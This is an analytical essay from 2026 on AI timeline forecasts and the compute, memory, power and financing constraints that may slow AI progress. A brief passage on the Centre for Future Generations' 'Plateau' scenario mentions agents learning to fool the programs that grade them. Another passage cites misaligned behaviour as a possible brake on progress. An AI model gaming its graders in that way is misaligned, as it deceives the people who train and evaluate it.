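The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and members of the public, conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, while the median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

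These dates already reflect each panellist's view of chips, money and regulation, and are not tied to any particular path for compute. That makes it hard to tell how much of the wait is due to compute and how much to doubts about the methods.

The panel's forecasts of time horizons are easier to compare with the model. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028. On 8 May, just before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings, or 10 months at the seven-month pace and 19 months if compute growth halves. Even at the slower pace, the horizon would reach eight hours in 2027. The experts either expected compute growth to fall by much more than half or were reluctant to extrapolate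 the trend. Reluctance seems more likely, because they also expected the 80% horizon to be only 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, which Mythos Preview had already nearly reached.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, forecasts much earlier dates. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount, to mid-2030. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that both had moved their dates for AGI later during 2025.

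The group's next forecast, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), relied less on time horizons. It gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and placed the automated coder at an uplift of 20. The excess must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Two other methods, one using time horizons and the other company revenue, gave similar dates. The same people chose the inputs for all three methods, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems. The group also judged that real progress was 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

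The AI Futures Project's model includes trends in compute and human labour, both of which grow more slowly the further ahead it projects. The group explained in reply to a reader that this pushes the late end of the forecast further out, because if the automated coder has not arrived after several years of fast growth, it could take a long time. The forecast assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates leave out any slowdown that governments impose.

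Brendan Halstead, the third author, gave the clearest figures for how late an automated coder might arrive. In the model, the chance of one was 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly because poor judgement and misaligned behaviour might hold AI systems back even as their technical skills improved. That leaves a 20% chance of no automated coder by January 2035, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. This is among the closest published estimates to the probability of a stall, though agents could keep improving and still fall short of this standard.

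### Published scenarios of a stall

Governments and research groups have mostly described a stall without estimating how likely it is. In a paper for the OECD, Hobbs and colleagues set out four paths to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They called all four plausible but gave none a probability.

In the OECD's stalled scenario, the horizon for software tasks doubles once more after 2025 and then stays at about four hours. In the month the paper came out, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was three times that. In the OECD's slower scenario, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. If the first takes seven months, the fifth takes 20, and all five take 63 months instead of 35. Halving compute growth from the start would stretch the same five doublings to 70 months, so the two kinds of slowdown cause similar delays up to that point. Afterwards they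 diverge, because the doublings in the OECD scenario keep getting longer.

The 30% figure is illustrative, and Hobbs and colleagues did not derive it from a forecast of compute. They are fairly optimistic about compute and think that by 2030 developers could carry out training runs 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, with electricity becoming the first limit at around that date. Yet they list shortages of infrastructure, energy and investment among the causes of a slowdown.

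The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes a similar path, "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. Compute plays an even smaller part in the "Plateau" scenario from the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, where AI loses momentum "long before it runs out of scale". Developers run short of useful data, agents learn to fool the programs that grade them instead of mastering their tasks, and investment in the United States stalls as a result. The scenario had models still failing at basic reasoning in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with that year's results in mathematics. A plateau could still come later, but Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model could not predict it, because it assumes that F stays a power law.

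## Chips, memory, power and building time

The compute that agents need comes from a short supply chain. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the processors, which Nvidia, Google and others design. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory that supplies the processors with data. TSMC joins processors and memory into finished chips, which cloud companies install in data centres that use as much electricity as a small city. The scarcest input limits the output of the whole chain. In late 2026 that input is probably memory, contrary to what forecasters expected two years earlier.

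### The 2024 forecast

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, estimates how large a training run could be feasible by the end of the decade. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, the largest run of 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's training run. The study also estimates the largest run that each physical input would allow. In the table, an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, and a gigawatt (GW) is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

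| Limit | Expected by 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Latency | delays typical of 2024 hardware | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible if someone was willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. It expected power to be the first limit and chips the second.

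The largest training runs have so far kept to the trend of fourfold growth a year. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. GPT-4, released 28 months earlier, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and fourfold annual growth from there gives almost exactly the Grok 4 figure. To reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, the largest run has to grow about threefold a year from Grok 4's level. Developers have probably trained larger models since Grok 4 without publishing the figures.

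The forecast was less accurate about which limits would matter most. Power has been a problem, but shortages of chip packaging and then of memory have held back the supply of compute more. The study named both shortages as the bottlenecks of 2024 but expected manufacturers to resolve them sooner than they have.

### Sales and installed stock

Quarterly sales of AI computing power are growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100. The group sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since the data do not yet include Nvidia's new Rubin chips. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that shipments of Google's own processors, called TPUs, doubled in computing power between the second and third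 quarters of 2026.

The installed stock, meaning all the chips sold so far that still work, has grown faster than annual sales. It has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, because sales surged in 2023 when the stock was very small. Its growth should now slow towards that of sales. If buyers had received 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year before, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate, then about 13 million of them were sold in 2025. If sales then grow 2.5-fold a year, the stock rises 2.7-fold in 2026, to 53 million, and 2.6-fold in 2027, to 137 million.

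These totals are slightly too high, because Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* database does not explicitly account for retired chips, and new chips take weeks or months to install. Even so, they are well ahead of the requirement in the 2024 study. The study estimated that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and assumed that one developer could get about a fifth of the world's supply. The worldwide stock would therefore need to be about 100 million, a level it passes during 2027 in this example.

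However, a developer would have to use all its chips for that one run. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users, and experiments take much of the rest. If only a fifth of a developer's chips are free for its largest run, the world needs 500 million H100-equivalents, which the same growth would supply in 2029. So chip output is roughly on course for the 2024 forecast, as long as sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year. That growth depends on three components.

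### Processors and packaging

An AI chip starts as a wafer, a disc of silicon on which TSMC etches many copies of a processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. The most advanced wafers are also used for phones and personal computers, and Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of them in 2025. That made processors the easiest component to get more of, because a designer that wants more wafers can outbid a phone maker rather than wait for a new factory.

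This reserve will not last long. If wafer output stayed flat and AI's use of it doubled every year, AI's share would rise from 12% to 96% in three years. Demand is also moving to the newest production lines, since Nvidia's Rubin needs TSMC's 3-nanometre process. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in October 2026 that the gap between supply and demand was still large. Customers were raising their orders while the company expanded, so Wei could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, as 郑 (2026) reports in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

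*台积电法说会* (张, 2026), an account of the same earnings call, reports that TSMC plans 13 plants for advanced processors and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six abroad. An additional 3-nanometre plant in Tainan should start mass production in the first half of 2028, less than two years after it was announced. TSMC has also brought forward its second Arizona plant to the third quarter of 2027. These plants won't add many wafers before late 2027, so until then any increase in the newest wafers for AI will have to come mainly from those used for other products.

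Packaging comes about eight weeks before shipment. TSMC sets the processor and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon, which carries thousands of short connections between them, packed more densely than ordinary packaging allows. Packaging was the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, and the four big designers took nearly all of TSMC's output, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

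TSMC then expanded faster than it had planned. At the end of 2023 it could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month. The 2024 study projected 33,000 to 35,000 by the end of 2024 and growth of 60% a year after that, or about 55,000 by the end of 2025. Actual capacity at the end of 2025 was 65,000 to 75,000. Epoch AI judges that the shortage eased during 2025, though the four designers still take more than 80% of the supply. The bottleneck had looked severe, but it eased in about a year once TSMC had a reason to invest.

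### Memory

Memory is still a constraint. A processor can calculate far faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies mounted next to the processor. Each generation needs more of it. Nvidia's H200 carries 141 gigabytes and its B300 carries 288. The four designers spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two thirds of the increase. In the second half of 2025, they bought nearly all the world's HBM.

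SK Hynix, the leading supplier of HBM, expects the shortage to last through 2030, as Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. On its October call with analysts, the company said customers want to buy more than twice what it can supply, according to 董 (2026) in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. Fourteen of them have signed long-term contracts that cover over half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. These contracts usually run for five years and are backed by deposits. Counting orders still under negotiation, the company considers its output effectively sold out through 2029. Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027 and cites market researchers who expect supply to stay tight in 2028, according to 권 (2026) in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*.

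New factories are of limited help because they take years to build and equip, and newer memory uses more of a factory's capacity. 권 reports that Samsung's next two generations of HBM have larger dies and need more steps to lay down metal wiring, so a factory produces fewer chips. SK Hynix told analysts much the same, and added that finer production processes no longer raise output as they used to.

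The company expects the total market for DRAM, the memory used to make HBM, to grow by only about 25% in 2027, while computing power sold has been growing by 150% a year. HBM can grow faster than DRAM as a whole if factories switch to it from memory for phones and computers, as they have since at least 2024. Ganglani notes that makers of phones, computers and game consoles are finding it hard to avoid raising prices. Switching can add less growth as AI's share of the market rises.

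Chip designers can also use less memory per chip. Some of SK Hynix's customers are moving from stacks of 12 memory dies to stacks of eight, so the same number of dies is enough for 50% more chips. Larger dies make up for part of the lost memory.

Suppliers have an interest in talking up a shortage, because it supports their prices and their shares. Five-year contracts with deposits are better evidence than forecasts, since buyers lose money if they don't need the memory. But at the end of October SK Hynix's shares were worth half their mid-year peak, partly because investors feared that data centres were being built too slowly to use all these chips. If they are right, data-centre construction would replace memory as the bottleneck.

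### Power

An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, but Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that a data centre needs 1,700 watts per chip once networking, cooling and other equipment are included. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s, which needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double that again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times the power of the Llama run, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

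Long waits for parts of the grid are a bigger obstacle than the cost of power. The study estimated that power in 2030 would cost about 40% as much as the chips, even if developers had to pay for all the power plants themselves. In 2024 a new transformer took up to two years to arrive, a new power plant waited five years on average for a connection to the American grid, and a transmission line took about ten years to complete. A gas or solar plant takes less than two years to build, so developers put generators next to their data centres and avoid as much of the grid as they can.

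On-site power has its own problems. Gas plants need pipelines, which the head of NextEra, the largest American utility company, has named as a likely obstacle. Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside its site in Pennsylvania, and two utilities objected that Amazon would avoid paying its share of grid costs.

So far the largest sites have kept growing anyway. The Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had about 1.1 GW of power in mid-2026, already above the low end of the range that the 2024 study gave for 2030. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. If that continues, the first 5 GW site will open in 2028.

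Epoch AI found from satellite images and permits that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Together with the trend in power, this implies that computing per watt grows about 1.4 times each year, faster than the 1.28 times that the 2024 study assumed. There is no equally good measure of power for the industry as a whole. SK Hynix's finance chief expects the power that cloud companies have secured to more than double in 2027, though his company sells memory and would benefit from that growth.

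### Training across sites, and the latency wall

A developer that cannot get 6 GW in one place can spread a training run over several sites. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra this way. Training can be split like this because it processes data in batches, and the sites only have to exchange results once per batch.

The distance between data centres limits a training run less than the volume of data they must exchange. Epoch AI considered a loop of optical fibre 11,000 kilometres long that connected data centres across the United States. Each exchange of results would take at least 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day run could fit in about 240 million exchanges. With 60 million tokens in each batch, that is enough for a run of 6 × 10^31 FLOP. But one switch of the best type available in 2024 would need about five seconds to pass on the updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters, which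 would limit the run to about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Developers can install more switches and fibre, and the cost is small next to that of the chips. With 8 to 32 better switches on each connection, the limit rises to between 3 × 10^29 and 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

Even within one building, training speed has a more basic limit, called the latency wall. The training program has to update the model after each batch before it can start the next. More chips can share the work on a batch, but the data must still pass through the model's layers in order, and the chips need time to exchange results at every layer. Larger batches would mean fewer updates, but beyond a certain point, called the critical batch size, extra data in a batch teaches the model very little more. A run therefore takes at least as long as the number of batches multiplied by the shortest possible time per batch, however many chips the developer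 has.

Epoch AI's estimate starts from a single matrix multiplication, the basic operation in a language model. It takes at least 4.5 microseconds on Nvidia hardware, and eight chips need another 9.2 microseconds to share the result. A layer has four multiplications in sequence, and the data passes through it once forwards and once backwards, so each layer adds at least 8 × 13.7 microseconds, or about 110 microseconds.

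A model with 700 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter (a common rule of thumb), would need about 233 million batches of 60 million tokens each. For the run to finish in nine months, each batch can take only a tenth of a second, which is enough for about 850 layers at 120 microseconds each. That run would use 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Communication between servers is slower, and at 400 microseconds per layer the largest possible run drops to 7 × 10^30 FLOP.

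Epoch AI estimated that latency limits training runs to between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP, a range that allows for uncertainty about batch sizes. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach the lower figure around the end of 2031. Engineers could raise the limit by connecting more chips within each server, linking servers more directly or designing models with fewer layers. Shortages of memory or power would slow training years before it reached this limit.

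### Lead times

Developers need a building before they can use chips and power. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that construction times would slow the growth of compute even without shortages. They estimated how long a developer must wait for compute at different scales.

| Investment in compute | What the developer waits for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
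| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
| About $3 billion | An ordinary data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre and its power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| About $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | About 2 years |
| About $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to a project's lead time. They expect investors to pay for one step, wait to see what the resulting products earn, and only then pay for the next. Longer projects therefore delay the next investment and slow the growth of compute. If the 2025 trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. With longer lead times, Edelman and Ho expect this around 2035. They are unsure how much time each tenfold increase adds, and at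 one point they give eight months and say it could be as little as four.

They also listed several objections to their argument. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when such projects usually took one to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money. A government that wanted to build quickly could pay for many steps at once, and robots might one day speed up construction.

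Events since then mostly support these replies. The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in less than two years. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana in late 2029 or 2030, but plans Epoch AI had collected by June 2026 show it with 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. The five-year memory contracts suggest that buyers aren't waiting for returns either. OpenAI's spending on compute was growing 2.2-fold a year when Edelman and Ho wrote, and is on course to triple in 2026.

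The same data contain one sign of a slowdown. If the record for computing capacity kept doubling every seven months, the largest site in January 2028 would have about 5 million H100-equivalents. Hyperion, the largest site known to be planned for that date, would be three or four months behind that trend. The gap may disappear as companies announce more sites, but it could grow if Hyperion opens late.

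The argument is stronger for factories than for data centres. Data centres consist of several buildings, and a developer can start using the first while the others are being built. A memory factory can't produce much until most of its equipment is in place. SK Hynix gives construction time as one of its reasons for expecting a shortage until 2030.

### Local opposition

Residents can also stop a data centre. In November 2026, people in parts of the United States voted on local measures about data centres. Opponents usually complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

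The United States matters most here, because about 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 has gone there. But a local vote covers only a small part of the country, and a company that loses one can try another county. Finding another site gets harder as projects grow. In 2024 the head of NextEra said that some places in the United States had room on the grid for a 1 GW data centre, but that a site for 5 GW would be hard to find. A handful of lost votes could therefore delay the largest projects. Since sites take up to two years to build, the effect on compute would mostly appear from 2028. The votes would matter much more if state governments also set limits in response, or if utilities took the votes as a reason to refuse large new customers.

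### How long the leading labs can outgrow the industry

An industry-wide compute shortage would not necessarily slow the labs that build the best agents, because they can take a larger share of the available compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used about 20 to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to Google and Meta, smaller developers, and systems that recommend videos, generate images or do scientific work.

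OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, faster than the world's. The time until a group of labs reaches 80% of all compute is

t = ln(0.8 / s) / ln(g / w)

where s is the group's share at the start, g is the yearly growth factor of its compute and w is that of the world's. The choice of 80% is arbitrary, but some compute will always go to other uses. The table assumes that the labs keep growing fourfold. For the world it uses both threefold growth, as in 2025, and 2.5-fold, the rate towards which the installed stock is slowing.

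| Share at the end of 2025 | World compute grows threefold a year | World compute grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, low estimate) | 4.8 years | 2.9 years |
| 30% (the same three, high estimate) | 3.4 years | 2.1 years |
| 38% (with Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab) | 2.6 years | 1.6 years |

The last row adds up the median figures for five labs in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), about 6.1 million H100-equivalents out of roughly 16 million in operation. This row is probably the most realistic, since Google and Meta are unlikely to give up their chips while their rivals expand. The labs would then run out of room to grow between mid-2027 and mid-2028. If only the first three grow this fast, they would run out between early 2028 and late 2030.

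Some of the room for growth is already being used up. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's first Colossus data centre and part of the second. That deal gave Anthropic more compute but did not change the three labs' combined share.

A lab can also move chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, so it could at most double its research compute, and only by turning away all its customers. That doubling equals six months of growth at a fourfold annual rate.

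Once the leading labs have most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's total. In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model, if compute growth fell from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, each doubling of the time horizon would take about 50% longer. To avoid that slowdown, the industry would have to build chips and data centres much faster than it does now. Epoch AI estimates that this would mean more than doubling investment every year from a base of around a trillion dollars, which it thinks is possible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy.

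## Whether the money will last

Companies build chip factories and data centres only while someone pays for them. So far, the money has come through AI labs, which rent chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google using what customers pay for their agents, plus a great deal of investors' money. More chips let the labs train better agents and serve more customers, which increases revenue and attracts more investment.

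The loop depends on forecasts, because labs have to order compute years before they know how much revenue it will bring in. It could break if customers stop raising their spending, if competition cuts prices as fast as use grows, or if the cloud companies run short of cash. It could also break sooner if investors start to expect any of these.

### What the labs earn and owe

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, a rate that would still multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year if sustained. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It mainly blamed compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long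 contracts. Without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, it would have made an operating profit. Price cuts and discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million.

Compute is the largest cost, and Anthropic's spending on it roughly quadruples every year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts that spending at nearly $10 billion for the quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

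Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Of this, $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The first year's payments are safe enough, since Anthropic had access to $146.6 billion in September and raised $81 billion from its stock market listing in November. Paying the remaining $825 billion depends on growth, because at the third-quarter pace, Anthropic's entire revenue would take twelve years to reach that amount.

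OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and 20% below its target. These figures come from anonymous Wall Street Journal sources, as relayed in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The company expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year and has about $130 billion, enough for nearly three years at that rate. It is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering the target. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts the company's operating loss for the last quarter at $13.5 billion.

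Two months of flat revenue are weak evidence, particularly after a quarter in which OpenAI's revenue grew 50%. Many early users disliked GPT-6.2, and Google's latest model has been gaining customers, so some of the missing revenue may have gone to rivals. That would hurt OpenAI without breaking the loop. But insiders also told the Journal that existing customers had stopped increasing their spending, which would be a problem for every lab if it spread. Anthropic's growth may have slowed too. Its run rate had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, and its third-quarter revenue works out to only $68 billion a year.

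### The cloud companies' cash

The cloud companies buy most of the chips, and until recently they could pay for them with profits from their other businesses. In June, Epoch AI compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. Capital spending was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

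Capital spending now exceeds operating cash flow at four of the five companies. Oracle had reached that point by June, and Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had reached it by the third quarter. For the companies other than Oracle, the table shows free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) and Epoch AI's forecast of when it would turn negative. The results come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) and the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

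| Company | Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | Free cash flow | Epoch AI's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | early 2027 |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | third quarter of 2028 |

Alphabet and Meta began spending more cash than they brought in earlier than the trend implied. One-off costs explain part of this, including a $5.2 billion European fine for Alphabet. Even without the fine, Alphabet would have had a shortfall. Over the 12 months to September, the four companies' combined free cash flow fell to $62 billion, from $209 billion a year earlier. All four are still profitable because accountants spread the cost of a server over its life.

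The four companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. More of that money has to come from outside the companies. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder. But its shares fell more than 12% the day after it reported results, and Meta's fell 7%. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, reads these falls as a sign of growing doubt about the spending.

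Lenders have been more willing to fund AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion that investors lent for Anthropic's data centres and chips, much of it before the company's revenue took off. In the largest deal, a company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected part but wanted 8.5% on the rest. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

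This is good evidence about 2026 and 2027, but Broadcom's guarantee could be weakest when lenders need it. If Anthropic stopped paying, demand for AI would probably have dropped elsewhere too. The chips would then sell for little, and Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion just as its own orders fell sharply.

### What a data centre has to earn

Epoch AI puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Suppose that 65% of the up-front cost goes on servers and networking and the rest on buildings and power, which is how Google's spending divided in the third quarter. Google expects servers to last six years. Suppose also that the buildings last 20 years and that investors want a return of 8% a year, close to what lenders charge on Anthropic's riskier debt. The yearly payment that returns a sum K with interest r over n years is

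K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

This comes to $5.3 billion a year for the servers, which cost $24.7 billion, and $1.4 billion a year for the buildings, which cost $13.3 billion. To cover these amounts and the running costs, the data centre has to earn about $7.6 billion a year.

A lab that rents the compute needs more revenue than that, because it also has to pay its staff and uses many of its chips for research. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in about $1.70 for every dollar it spent on compute and roughly broke even. The last column applies the same ratio.

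| Servers' useful life | What the data centre must earn a year | Revenue a lab needs to rent it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $7.6 billion | $13 billion |
| 4 years | $9.7 billion | $16 billion |
| 3 years | $11.8 billion | $20 billion |

The four companies' capital spending for 2026 would pay for about 19 such data centres. On the six-year assumption, AI customers would have to spend about $250 billion a year to justify them. The trillion dollars of capital spending in 2027 would add another $340 billion a year, bringing the total to $590 billion. These figures are too high, since Amazon also builds warehouses and Meta earns its return from better advertising, but they give a sense of scale. OpenAI and Anthropic together now take in about $120 billion a year. Their revenue would reach $590 billion in a year and a half if it tripled every year, but would take four years if it grew by 50% a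 year. By then, the servers bought in 2026 would be well over halfway through their lives.

### Whether investors will be disappointed

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told the Guardian in January 2026 that AI might run into a difficulty that nobody foresees and nobody can solve quickly, though he called this scenario unlikely (Milmo, *‘We could hit a wall’*). "And that could be a real [financial] crash," he said, because many of the people investing trillions expect progress to continue at its current pace. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital wrote that only artificial general intelligence would justify the spending that companies were proposing for the next decade.

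A crash could happen even if AI products keep improving. An industry that has built for threefold growth can go bankrupt if it grows by only 50%.

The analyst Benedict Evans told the Guardian that the sums were large but not impossible, since the oil and gas industry invests about $600 billion a year. The four cloud companies alone have since passed that figure. Sales are better evidence that the money will last. You and Bye (2026) found in *An update on AI's most important number* that the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August. They expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if models stop improving, because many businesses have not yet adopted existing agents. In the spring, Epoch AI's researchers estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them was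 growing only three- to fourfold (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

You and Bye caution that coding agents may have caused a single burst of growth, as ChatGPT did in 2023, and that another burst would need agents that can take on larger projects or other kinds of office work. You and Bye's sales total is somewhat inflated because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its share.

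The cloud companies' rapid sales growth is less reassuring than it looks, because part of it comes from the AI investment boom itself. Google's cloud revenue doubled in the year to the third quarter, and Microsoft's and Amazon's grew by 48% and 39%. But AI labs are among these companies' biggest customers, and they get some of their money from their own suppliers. *When it all comes crashing down* (2025), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives the example of Nvidia, which agreed to invest $100 billion in OpenAI while OpenAI planned to buy more Nvidia chips.

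Even without a crash, spending can't keep growing at 70% a year for long. At that rate it would pass $2 trillion in 2028, while JPMorgan expects the large cloud companies' operating cash flow to be a little over $900 billion in 2027, as Fortune (2026) reports. Lenders could fill a gap that large only if they were confident of much higher revenue. A gradual slowdown seems more likely than a sudden stop, because the companies have so much cash and so many signed contracts.

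### What a crash would do

A crash would not switch off the chips. In the example above, running the data centre costs about an eighth of what it has to earn in total. An owner who cannot repay the debt may lose the site, but the new owner will still make money by renting out the chips at a fraction of the old price. Existing agents would keep working and would probably get cheaper. A lab with cash in hand could even rent more compute than before. There is no such glut now. The rise in chip rental prices in early 2026 came after years in which they fell by about 30% a year, as Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

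Growth would suffer. The table continues the example from the section on chips, with 53 million H100-equivalents installed worldwide at the end of 2026, including 33 million that buyers received that year. It assumes that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year.

| Spending from 2027 | Installed at the end of 2027 | Installed at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 137 million | 345 million |
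| Spending stays at the 2026 level | 97 million | 153 million |
| Spending halves and stays there | 75 million | 103 million |

Even if spending halved, the stock of compute would grow by about 40% a year. In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model, growth that slow would eventually make each doubling of the time horizon take more than two and a half times as long. Epoch AI likewise sees no reason to expect progress to halt if spending stops rising, since labs could keep training new models on the chips they have.

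The table may be too pessimistic about the first year, because chips already on order would keep arriving and manufacturers would cut their prices. But it leaves out the effect on research. A lab short of money will cut back on experiments and keep serving paying customers. One of Todd's readers adds that a crash would stop the inflow of new researchers. Google could carry on more easily than OpenAI because it has advertising profits, whereas OpenAI depends on investors.

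Recovery might also be slow. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, has warned that chipmakers, builders, labs and private lenders would all lose income at once, according to Fortune (2026). Construction firms have little money in reserve, and if many of them failed, the industry would have to rebuild its construction capacity.

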